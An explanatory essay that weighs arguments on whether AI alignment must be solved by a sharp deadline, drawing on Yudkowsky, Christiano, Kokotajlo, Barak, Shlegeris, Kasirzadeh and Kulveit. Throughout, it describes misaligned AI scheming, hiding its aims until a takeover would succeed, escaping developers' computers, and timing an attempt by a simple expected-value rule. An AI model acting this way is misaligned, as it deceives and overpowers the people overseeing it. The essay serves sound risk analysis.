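# Does AI alignment face a sharp deadline?

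## What a deadline for alignment would mean

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because engineers train a large AI model on vast amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the model ends up with abilities, and possibly priorities, that they only partly understand. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), Alex Turner, a safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, described the problem in roughly those terms in October 2026 and also called trustworthy AI a solvable scientific problem. If both claims are true, it matters whether researchers find the solution in time.

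When a present-day chatbot misbehaves, its developer can usually notice, withdraw the model and retrain it. Some researchers fear a system that could stop developers from doing so, and alignment would have to be solved before such a system is built. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds at virtually everything. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would have both reason and ability to kill everyone. Adler points out in his review that their claim concerns a system nobody has built yet, and that it would not apply if progress tapers off first. The case for solving alignment first also holds for a less capable system, provided it could overpower the people who would otherwise correct it, because nobody could then go back and repair a failure (Yudkowsky speaks of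 the "first critical try").

So far this requirement specifies an order but no date. Dates come from forecasts of when such a system will arrive, which were common in 2026. In September, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. Asked how long they had to act, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", as NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reported. Later that autumn, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that humanity's actions over the next year would greatly affect the future. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* presented his post as a warning about a point of no return, but in the passage it quoted, he describes a period of high stakes without identifying a moment after which it would be too late to act.

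Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher behind the method of training chatbots on human feedback, defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems, instead of humans, decide what happens on Earth. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), he called a takeover something like a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September, he had estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years.

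These are different kinds of claim. Hinton named a year for lawmakers to act. Christiano gave subjective probabilities, and the higher one depends on a condition that people could change. Nobody here named a date after which alignment research stops mattering, although a reader who sees the claims as headlines could easily think someone did.

### Three separate questions

A sharp deadline, in the strict sense, is a single point after which unfinished alignment work can no longer prevent catastrophe. This definition raises three separate questions: whether such a point exists, whether anyone could locate it beforehand, and whether it helps to plan around it. People who argue about deadlines tend to confuse these questions, as if showing that the point exists also answered the other two.

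Alignment could have a sharp deadline even if nobody can predict its date. An old bridge will collapse at some load, but an engineer without the drawings can't tell which lorry will be too heavy, so she posts a weight limit well below her best guess and inspects the cracks. An alignment deadline with an unknown date may call for a similar margin. A team that plans only for one forecast year could be unprepared if the deadline comes early and have too few long-term projects if it comes late.

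Defining a threshold clearly is also easier than showing that it is the right one. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra offers a fairly concrete candidate, "self-sufficient AI". This means AI systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing their own population without human labour. An observer could probably tell whether the world had reached that point. But AI systems that still depended on human workers might already have power over those workers, in which case alignment work could have stopped helping well before Cotra's threshold.

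Planning around a date can be useful even if there is no sharp deadline. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research group Forethought, compares projects under different timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In its comparison, outreach to high-school and college students looks much less valuable if the forecast year is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045, while detailed plans for using today's safety techniques look most valuable when time is short. Many other strategies do well across a range of dates. The forecast only has to be accurate enough to separate slow projects from quick ones, and a funder can use it this way without believing that anything irreversible will happen in the forecast year.

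### Four shapes the problem could take

Disagreements about deadlines are often disagreements about the shape of the danger over time. Four simple shapes cover most of what people have in mind, each here with an invented example:

- A cliff at a known date: a company will switch on a system able to take over on 1 March, and an alignment method that is ready on 2 March is useless.
- A cliff at an unknown date: one of the next fifty training runs will produce a system able to overpower its developers, and nobody can tell which.
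- Risk that adds up steadily: imperfectly aligned AI agents run banks and power grids, and every year brings the same small chance of a failure that spreads beyond repair.
- Opportunities that shrink by degrees: a law requiring outside inspection of AI models would pass easily this year, with difficulty in three years, and perhaps only in a weakened form in six.

The value of alignment research that arrives a year late depends on whether there is a sharp deadline. Research that misses such a deadline is worth nothing. If risk instead accumulates over time, late research can't undo the year of exposure, but it lowers the danger in every later year. If opportunities gradually shrink, late research can still help, but it takes more effort or has a smaller effect.

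A deadline with a known date is mostly a limiting case, since it would require a fixed release schedule and certainty about what the released system could do. The speakers of 2026 claimed neither. An unknown deadline can be just as sharp, but it strengthens the case for a method that is half as good and usable tomorrow over one that needs five undisturbed years. It also raises the question of whether there will be any warning, and Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this in his essay on why AI will have no fire alarm. A gradually shrinking opportunity can also end in a sharp deadline. For example, inspection laws might get harder to pass each year until a system arrives that makes them irrelevant.

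### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the date to plan by is the point of no return, when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That point may come before AI systems visibly take charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project, had career advice in mind. Someone who spends six years on credentials before working on AI risk needs to know whether the work can still make a difference in year seven. Kokotajlo found the same idea in the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that for existential risks in general, attention belongs on the time when people can still act. Ord's example is climate change, where the effects come long after the causes.

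Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could be too late to prevent an AI takeover while humans still appear to be in charge. In one, a superhuman AI agent is still in its "box", cut off from the outside world, and nobody knows how to align it. Other groups are about to build and deploy their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The only systems available to oppose theirs would also be unaligned. The takeover might take years, but in this example nobody could have prevented it once the other groups were close to building theirs.

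In another example, which involves no superhuman system, weak and narrow AIs spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People who see the danger then wish they had done safety research earlier or built a political movement when the opposition was weaker.

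In Kokotajlo's remaining example, AI isn't very capable at anything except persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, because the factions with the most data and money hold everyone's attention. He adds a variant in which the community working on AI risk falls apart or gets worse at seeking the truth.

He attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, and some are harder to reverse than others. In the case of the boxed system, time has fairly literally run out. A profitable industry that nobody dares restrain, or a public too divided to listen, is a bad political situation, and those sometimes improve. In two of the scenarios, people lose their influence over the outcome before any system could take over by its own strength, so monitoring only capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which a system becomes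 dangerous in a new way) would miss the point of no return.

People watching the economy could also fail to notice the deadline passing. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return may come years before AI speeds up world economic growth. Factories and products take years to spread, whereas an unaligned AI might only have to neutralise its opposition, for instance by helping to convince the authorities that its safety method had worked. He compares this to European conquest, though he calls the analogy far from perfect. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He also allows that the point of no return could come when growth accelerates or years afterwards,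 so growth figures are a poor guide to its timing.

Kokotajlo doesn't insist on a single date, although his title refers to one. In the original post, he concedes that influence over the future might be lost over several years, and that the loss might have already begun. The later essay goes further and says the loss will probably be gradual and extended. This moves his argument somewhat away from a sharp deadline and towards a shrinking opportunity. His advice still applies, because a plan that produces results only after most influence is gone is a poor plan, however quickly that influence was lost.

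The point of no return also depends on who "we" are. A doctoral student whose results need four years to matter may already be too late to affect a system, while a government could still order the system's owner to switch it off. A new treaty or a better way of inspecting models moves the point of no return later, even if the AI hasn't changed. A forecaster who gives one date for everybody would have to say whose ability to act it assumes.

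### Step risk, state risk and the hazard rate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, helps to sort these shapes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the standard definitions. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

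*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the risks of AI to those facing a heart patient. Untreated coronary disease brings a small risk of death every day, which adds up over time. This is called a state risk. Bypass surgery is a step risk because it brings a much larger risk all at once, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years.

The hazard rate measures a state risk. It is the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it. With a constant hazard rate h per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n, so a hazard of 1% a year gives a chance of about 9.6% over ten years and 39.5% over fifty. The average wait for a catastrophe is roughly 1/h years. Bostrom uses this to calculate that people who kept the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, would live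 about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Hazard rates can change over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the hazard of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential economic growth adds the same amount to the hazard each year.

The same probability over a period can describe different kinds of risk. Christiano's 15% over three years could come from a constant hazard of about 5.3% a year, or from a 50% chance that somebody launches a dangerous system within the three years and a 30% chance that the launch goes wrong. If the hazard is constant, an extra year under the same conditions adds another year's risk. If the danger comes from the launch, postponing it for a year doesn't add to that danger, and reduces it if alignment improves in the meantime.

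*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats superintelligence as a step risk, arguing that total risk would shoot up when the first one appears and then probably stop rising. Either the catastrophe would have happened, or the superintelligence would be able to prevent all others. That it could prevent all others is a large assumption. The arrival of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and it left a danger that has lasted ever since. A world with many powerful and mostly aligned AI systems might similarly face a step risk at the start and a continuing risk afterwards. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of small advances and deployments rather than a single "launch". He assumes a single launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see, and he expects the conclusions to carry over to messier cases.

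Even a pure step risk doesn't set a date. A patient can put off an operation until a better surgeon is available, though they have to live with the disease in the meantime. A world with one careful AI developer could likewise wait until alignment was ready. The deadline comes from the developers who won't wait, as in Kokotajlo's example of the boxed system. His AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If such a delay is feasible, the time left for alignment depends partly on policy, and a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive has to include a guess about what governments and companies will agree to.

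## The argument for one decisive threshold

The best-known case for a sharp deadline comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. It starts from a difficulty about testing and needs no forecast. In outline:

1. Developers can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over.
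2. The first system able to take over will differ from those weaker systems in ways that affect whether the method works.
3. If the method fails on that system, nobody can correct the failure, because the system can stop them.
4. The method therefore has to work there on the first try, without a rehearsal under the real conditions.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the threshold as a gap between "before" and "after". In a passage Adler quotes, they call crossing that gap the greatest difficulty in aligning superintelligence.

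The argument depends mostly on the second step, which they illustrate with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you were thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, and first let him play dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out, so he has reason to behave well whatever he is like. He would face a different choice if he commanded a real army. An AI under test is in the same position as Bob in the town if it can tell that it has no realistic chance of taking over.

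Developers could try to fake the opportunity with a convincing simulation. But to know that the AI was convinced, they would need a theory of how it thinks, and they could confirm that theory only by giving the AI a real opportunity. The theory could also become outdated if the system changes a lot as it becomes more capable, or if it builds successors that work differently internally from anything the researchers studied.

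For the third step, Adler gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that escapes its developers' computers and spreads across the internet like a virus, after which nobody can unplug it. He contrasts this with the Mars Polar Lander, a probe that seems to have crashed because its engineers hadn't perfectly anticipated what it would encounter. That failure cost more than a hundred million dollars, but with enough money and a few years they could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get a new machine right on the first try when they have a solid theory of it, but they think AI researchers have no such theory.

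One obvious objection is that we could detect a failure early and switch the system off before it can escape. Adler replies that the detection scheme would then have to work on the first try. He admits he is torn about this, because extra safeguards ought to add some robustness. His doubt seems justified, since a second safeguard can still help even if it must also work the first time.

### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

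Yudkowsky and Soares also think something like an overnight leap from feeble to all-powerful AI is fairly likely, and explain why in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book. Their main illustration is nuclear fission. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation, so a reaction that starts with N neutrons has N × k^n after n generations.

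With k at 0.98, about 13% of the starting number of neutrons remain after 100 generations. With k at 1.02, there are about 7.2 times as many as at the start. After 1,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than two billionths of its original size, while the second has grown to about 400 million times its original size (in theory, since a real reactor or bomb would have changed long before then). The physics is the same on both sides of k = 1, but adding a little uranium can raise k enough to decide whether the reaction fizzles or runs away. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect.

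Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of another threshold in human evolution. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger, and it evolved to that size in small steps. Humans went to the moon without an extra brain module for engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares list several things that might take AI across a similar threshold, such as better long-term memory or the point at which AI systems can build smarter AI systems. They don't claim to know which of these matters or how near it is. Adler points out that nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction grows out of control, but nobody has such a number for AI.

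The neutron example shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. Whether AI behaves this way depends on whether its development involves a self-reinforcing process with something like k. AI systems doing AI research are the best candidate. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, progress keeps accelerating; otherwise it slows. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was working on alignment at OpenAI when he reviewed the book in 2025, gives a rough estimate for a generous version of this process. If one model takes eight months to train, its successor four, the next two and so on, the infinite series adds up to 16 months. That is very fast but not instantaneous, and Barak doubts that progress will follow even this schedule, because large gains in computing power require new chips and data centres.

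Christiano is also sceptical. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, argues that AI systems will gradually get better at improving themselves, much as human researchers do, so being "smart enough to improve itself" is not a crucial threshold. He thinks Yudkowsky applies the comparison with primates poorly, and he finds hard thresholds even less plausible than Yudkowsky's general expectation of fast progress. The fairly smooth rise in measured AI abilities so far can't settle whether a decisive threshold exists, because k also rises smoothly.

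This dispute matters less than it may seem to. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe threshold effects as their best guess and add that "our arguments do not hinge upon it". The catastrophe they imagine in the book comes from systems not far beyond human ability. Their argument depends on a change in the consequences of failure, which can happen while ability rises steadily.

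Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a jump might come, it would be a mistake to wait to act until AI is slightly better than every human at everything, because there may be very little time left by then.

### What earlier failures can teach

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try, which Christiano rejects. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, standards for interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model) that nobody can yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions. These give them something to work on and ways to tell whether they are making progress.

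He also doubts that an alignment method has to go from weak systems to very strong ones in a single step. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, and he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would prevent this. He thinks researchers can study even deception in advance, where an AI changes its behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If they can't solve deception, alignment fails, but solving it would let them see and study the other problems.

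Christiano still thinks AI systems could permanently disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, and he expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones. In ordinary engineering, a product that doesn't work doesn't sell, so its makers have to fix it. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes alignment vastly harder as an institutional problem, but not so much harder as a scientific one.

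Yudkowsky answered in 2025, in the online discussion of an introductory essay from MIRI. He described a case in which two dozen things change between AI systems whose failures people survive and those whose failures they don't. Twelve show up early in weaker systems, and careful researchers imagine six more and look for them. The remaining six surprise everyone, a third of the solutions that worked in testing fail, and people don't survive.

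The numbers in Yudkowsky's example are invented, and the conclusion depends on how the solutions work together, as another participant pointed out. Suppose there are three safeguards with independent failures, each with a two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises. If all three have to hold, the chance of success is 8/27, or about 30%. If any one is enough (say, three separate monitors, each able to trigger a shutdown), it is 26/27, or about 96%. Real safeguards would probably share some weaknesses, and if they always failed together, three would be no better than one. The example is therefore a good reason to worry about safeguards with a common flaw, but it can't show that a one-third failure rate is fatal in general.

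Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which studies how to get safe work out of AI systems nobody fully trusts, made a more basic objection in the same discussion. He argued that it is normal to test a machine under one set of conditions and use it under another, and that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that a method will probably fail on systems able to take over, one has to say what about those systems would break it. Shlegeris thinks the danger comes mainly from AIs that are already working against their developers, since they would hide this until they could win.

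Shlegeris therefore compares the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to take over with the level at which they could. If they want to long before they can, researchers can study that motive in systems too weak to act on it. If they can long before they want to, researchers will have very capable AIs without hostile aims to help them prepare. The worst case is that AIs reach both levels at the same time, and Shlegeris sees no strong argument that they would.

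Kokotajlo answered the first of these hopes by saying that findings from hostile AIs far too weak to win must still carry over to strong ones, and that the change from weak to strong is itself large. He compared the problem to a satellite with two modes that run on substantially different code, where the engineers may test only one mode and must launch in the other. Much of the code might be the same, and the satellite might work, but nobody would call it tested.

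### Is there a line at all?

Barak objects that the book divides a continuous process in two. He expects AI systems to pass human level at different skills at different times, over a long series of models from several companies, with no single model obviously being the first superintelligence. He also finds "takeover" hard to define. An AI that controlled the United States would presumably count, but it is less clear whether one that controlled North Korea, or a single company that keeps growing, would.

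Barak argues that under these conditions, alignment methods would face a series of slightly harder problems, and people would have each new generation of AI to help with defence and research. A method that was going to fail should first cause accidents of increasing size. "I don't think it's one shot", he wrote. He doesn't conclude that AI will be safe, because humanity is capable of wasting every shot it gets.

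Yudkowsky replied that the gap lies between failures people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observers. Even if the transition is smooth, he argued, methods still have to carry over from one to the other. In the MIRI discussion he compared this to a city raising a dragon that will grow big enough to burn it down. The city has to rely on what it learned from the baby dragon, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, and having a hundred dragons with a hundred different owners wouldn't help.

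When another participant pressed Barak on whether AIs would ever be able to take over, he agreed that they could do enormous damage, quite possibly up to extinction, if they were built into all the world's infrastructure and suddenly turned malicious together. He hopes researchers will have good ways to measure and monitor the risk by then. So he and Yudkowsky both expect a time when failure could be fatal, but they disagree about how well people will understand the systems when it comes. Barak has difficulty saying exactly when that time will begin, but this doesn't show that it won't come.

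Continuous progress may even prolong the problem. A commenter on Barak's review suggested that people face a repeated game that they can lose only once, rather than a single chance to succeed. They align one superintelligence, and the next year somebody builds a smarter one. If each of ten generations had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten did would be about 60%. Independence is probably too pessimistic, because a well-aligned system could help to align its successor. Still, the phrase "the first critical try" is slightly misleading if other critical tries follow.

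### Would a weaker system try?

The argument depends largely on what a misaligned AI does while its chances of taking over are still poor. If the probability of a successful takeover rises gradually from zero, some systems may attempt one at 5% or 10% and get caught. Their failure would be a warning shot, a real but survivable incident that shows the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis doesn't rule this out. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* starts from that thesis and examines how likely a successful warning shot is.

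Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt 0, and let p be its chance of success if it tries now. Let w be the value of waiting, which reflects the chance that the AI, or something with the same goals, will get its way later. An AI that maximises expected value tries as soon as p exceeds w. Even if p rises smoothly, whether any warning comes before a successful takeover depends on w.

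The threshold w could be low. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* points out that an AI under test may have little time before its developers discard it, and the more capable systems that replace it are unlikely to share its peculiar goals. Acting at poor odds might then be its best option, if success would be valuable enough. *Can the AI afford to wait* uses the same reasoning to conclude that AI systems might try to seize power earlier, and at a lower level of capability, than one would otherwise expect. An AI with a w of 0.05 would act once its chance of success passed 5%, and would probably fail.

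On the other hand, if successive AIs share goals or can pass theirs on, w could be close to 1, and the early systems would behave perfectly. Barak finds this hard to believe. He says present systems aren't perfect at anything, and with many copies running at several companies, at least some would slip up. Commenters on his review replied that researchers may only catch the systems that hide badly, and would then have to guess about those that hide well. A co-author of Barak's research on scheming (AIs covertly pursuing their own goals) went further, expecting observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default, which would look like progress whether or not the AIs had become less inclined to scheme.

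In one participant's example, an AI's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try when it reaches 23%, so everything looks fine for 22 days. A very cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The company would probably contain it and learn something. But nobody knows what a real AI's threshold would be, or whether AIs decide this way.

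Collecting warnings of this kind is also dangerous. If five separate systems each made an attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 41%.

The more general reply to Barak is that incentives change once success is likely. Even a system with terrible goals has good reason to cooperate while it would almost certainly fail, but it loses that reason once it would almost certainly win. Its good behaviour up to that point is therefore weak evidence about what it will do next. A participant who made this argument under Barak's review also allowed that an AI might gamble on a 10% chance of success if it expected stronger rivals. Early attempts are compatible with a real change in incentives, but researchers can't count on the AIs that gamble early resembling those that wait.

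Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast for developers to catch several AIs seizing data centres, and learn from them, before one succeeded. He said that if he did expect such a series of failures, he would also expect several chances to learn how to control systems of that strength.

### Three years with near-human systems

Another argument under MIRI's introductory essay was about how much extra time would help. Shlegeris complained that the essay wrongly presents AI as overtaking humans at almost any task nearly as soon as it can do the task at all. He argued that if AIs roughly as good as human professionals exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, people will face superintelligence in a very different world. AI's importance will be far more obvious, and researchers will be able to study near-human systems, put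 them to work on alignment and use them to guard against stronger ones.

A defender of the essay asked whether such a three-year window would change the conclusion. Shlegeris answered that it makes the likelihood of a takeover much more complicated to analyse, and that after doing the analysis he thinks a takeover is three times less likely. He didn't set out the analysis there, so the figure is best read as his judgement. He also put the overall chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

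Another critic thought such a period might go well if AIs don't start scheming until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything, and people use the time in between to hand alignment research over to them. The critic considered scheming to be about 60% likely to start that late, and the whole scenario perhaps 35% likely.

MIRI's side replied that people who hope to make the most of the window are too confident about what it will look like. Each of their scenarios for avoiding disaster has some chance of coming true, but if the scenarios tend to fail for the same reasons, having many of them adds less than it seems to. It is also unclear whether near-human AIs would speed up safety research more than they speed up the race towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky was blunter and doubted that two more years would save Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He allowed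 that if a couple of years of testing were enough, the world might be able to get that time by less drastic means than a global shutdown of superintelligence research.

This reply doesn't resolve Shlegeris's underlying complaint. He argued that even someone who believes the window wouldn't help should mention it, since many informed readers who disagree with MIRI do so because they think those years could make the difference. The argument about a first critical try also doesn't seem enough, on its own, to establish whether three years would cut the risk by two-thirds or by almost nothing. That depends on how quickly researchers learn and what they do with the time.

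If the premises hold, there will be a first system whose misalignment nobody could correct, and the methods that keep it safe have to be ready before anyone builds it. That would be a sharp deadline in the strict sense, even if ability rises smoothly. The threshold separates situations where people can still correct a misaligned system from those where they can't, but it has no date attached. Adler notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim in the book that superintelligence will arrive soon or within any particular period. Like Kokotajlo's point of no return, the threshold can also move without any change in the AI, for instance if better computer security or trustworthy AIs on the human side make a takeover harder.

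## The argument that risk accumulates

The argument about a first critical try concerns a single system that nobody can correct. But a catastrophe might also build up from failures that people survive, each of which leaves society a little weaker. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts these two possibilities in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover.

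On Kasirzadeh's "decisive" hypothesis, superintelligence causes the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually wears down society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include misinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, which people usually discuss as ethical or social problems. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

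Kasirzadeh regards the decisive hypothesis as the conventional view and quotes Ord as an explicit supporter. Ord says that by a catastrophe he means a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum, and that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". He clearly thinks there is such a moment, but it is less clear that he thinks it must come without a long build-up. His definition would still apply if a society declined for fifty years before the moment it failed. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis might also satisfy it, because it ends with a triggering event.

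### From separate harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh relies on systems analysis, which studies how interacting parts produce effects that none of them would produce alone. She treats the economy, politics and the military as connected parts of one global system. Her pathway to catastrophe runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different AI systems cause local harm.
2. The harm spreads to other parts of society that depend on the damaged part.
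3. Harms from different sources make one another worse. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may meet resistance, for example, and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further.
4. Society gets worse at correcting itself, until it reaches a critical threshold where a fairly small shock can bring it down.

The decline doesn't have to be steady. Kasirzadeh draws it as a zigzag, since societies may partly recover between disruptions.

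Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, when deepfakes and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance is so common that people censor themselves.

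Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided and distrustful for governments to restore order easily. Errors in the AI systems that support healthcare and communications, which used to be minor, get worse in the chaos. Countries busy with their own crises fail to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover. If society had been healthier beforehand, the same cyberattack might have caused only about a month of severe disruption.

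The figures in this scenario are invented, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is. The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, seems the weakest. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

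She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves setting the critical thresholds to future work and lists reliable early-warning signals among the open questions. Her account therefore can't yet be used to judge how close society is to those thresholds.

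### Why institutions respond to people

A society could also lose control of its future without a blackout or a war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to function. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also by being needed. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always been needed.

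People supply most of the work in the economy and most of the demand. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she has the money because she also does useful work. If AI replaces human labour, most money no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want.

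Culture depends on people to hold ideas and pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. AI systems that write, select and spread ideas could weaken that limit. An ideology hostile to human life might then survive with few human followers.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that mass education and political rights spread partly because states needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders. A government that used AI systems to guard a ministry or process its files would have less reason to worry about such refusals.

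Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive these changes, even if no AI seeks power. A firm that waits for human approval will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a government that keeps AI out of its army may fall behind its neighbours. People will also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to do without AI later.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence between institutions can work against the public as well as protect it. The state may restrain companies, but companies can also influence the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues also think a remedy in one place may add to the strain elsewhere.

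### One chain of losses

The steps they describe could fit together as follows in an invented country. The government gets most of its money from taxes on wages. Then one bank replaces its clerks with AI and cuts its fees, and the other banks copy it to keep their customers. Once most industries have done the same, wages make up a small part of national income and profits from AI a large part. The government taxes those profits and pays every citizen an allowance.

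The allowance keeps people fed, but it also makes them dependent on the government. The government used to depend on citizens for its income, so it had a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this change to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar revenue and can give less attention to their populations. Norway is a partial counterexample because it stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and its citizens still pay plenty of tax.

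Next, the government automates much of its police force and can break up protests before they grow. AI companies, which now provide most of the government's revenue, lobby against limits on their products and pay for media that describe the change as progress. Some citizens vote to bring back human jobs, but doing so would cut revenue and leave the country behind its competitors, so the government finds reasons not to.

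In one scenario, elections continue, but ministers increasingly rely on AI to write and interpret laws. Each AI system does what its operator asks. Eventually, companies run by AI can outbid people for land and energy, and necessities such as food become hard to afford. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but have little say over where society is going.

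In a simplified model in the paper, based on work by economists, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People who watched only their pay might therefore mistake the early stages for good news. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

### An earlier version with two endings

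Before either of these papers, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a gradual loss of control followed, in some cases, by a sudden one. The gradual loss happens because machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime, for example, but it is harder to tell whether actual crime has fallen. At first people notice and fix gaps between the measure and the goal. As society gets more complicated, they rely on AI to do this too, and human intentions matter less and less. Christiano thinks there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

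In the abrupt part of *What failure looks like*, training has produced some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while good behaviour earns them more responsibility. Their incentives change once society depends on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off the first failures, which put other systems under strain, and people lose control quickly. The paper also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored.

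Christiano says these are the most important problems if researchers fail to solve alignment. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough, because a society can drift away from human interests even while each system works as intended.

### Does accumulation remove the sharp point?

Kasirzadeh's pathway still has a critical threshold and a trigger, so a long accumulation may end in a fairly sharp deadline. In her thought experiment, the cyberattack is the tipping point. Suppose society could have absorbed that attack in 2032 but not in 2038. Repairing some of the damage in 2036 might still have prevented the collapse, but the same work would have been too late after the blackouts.

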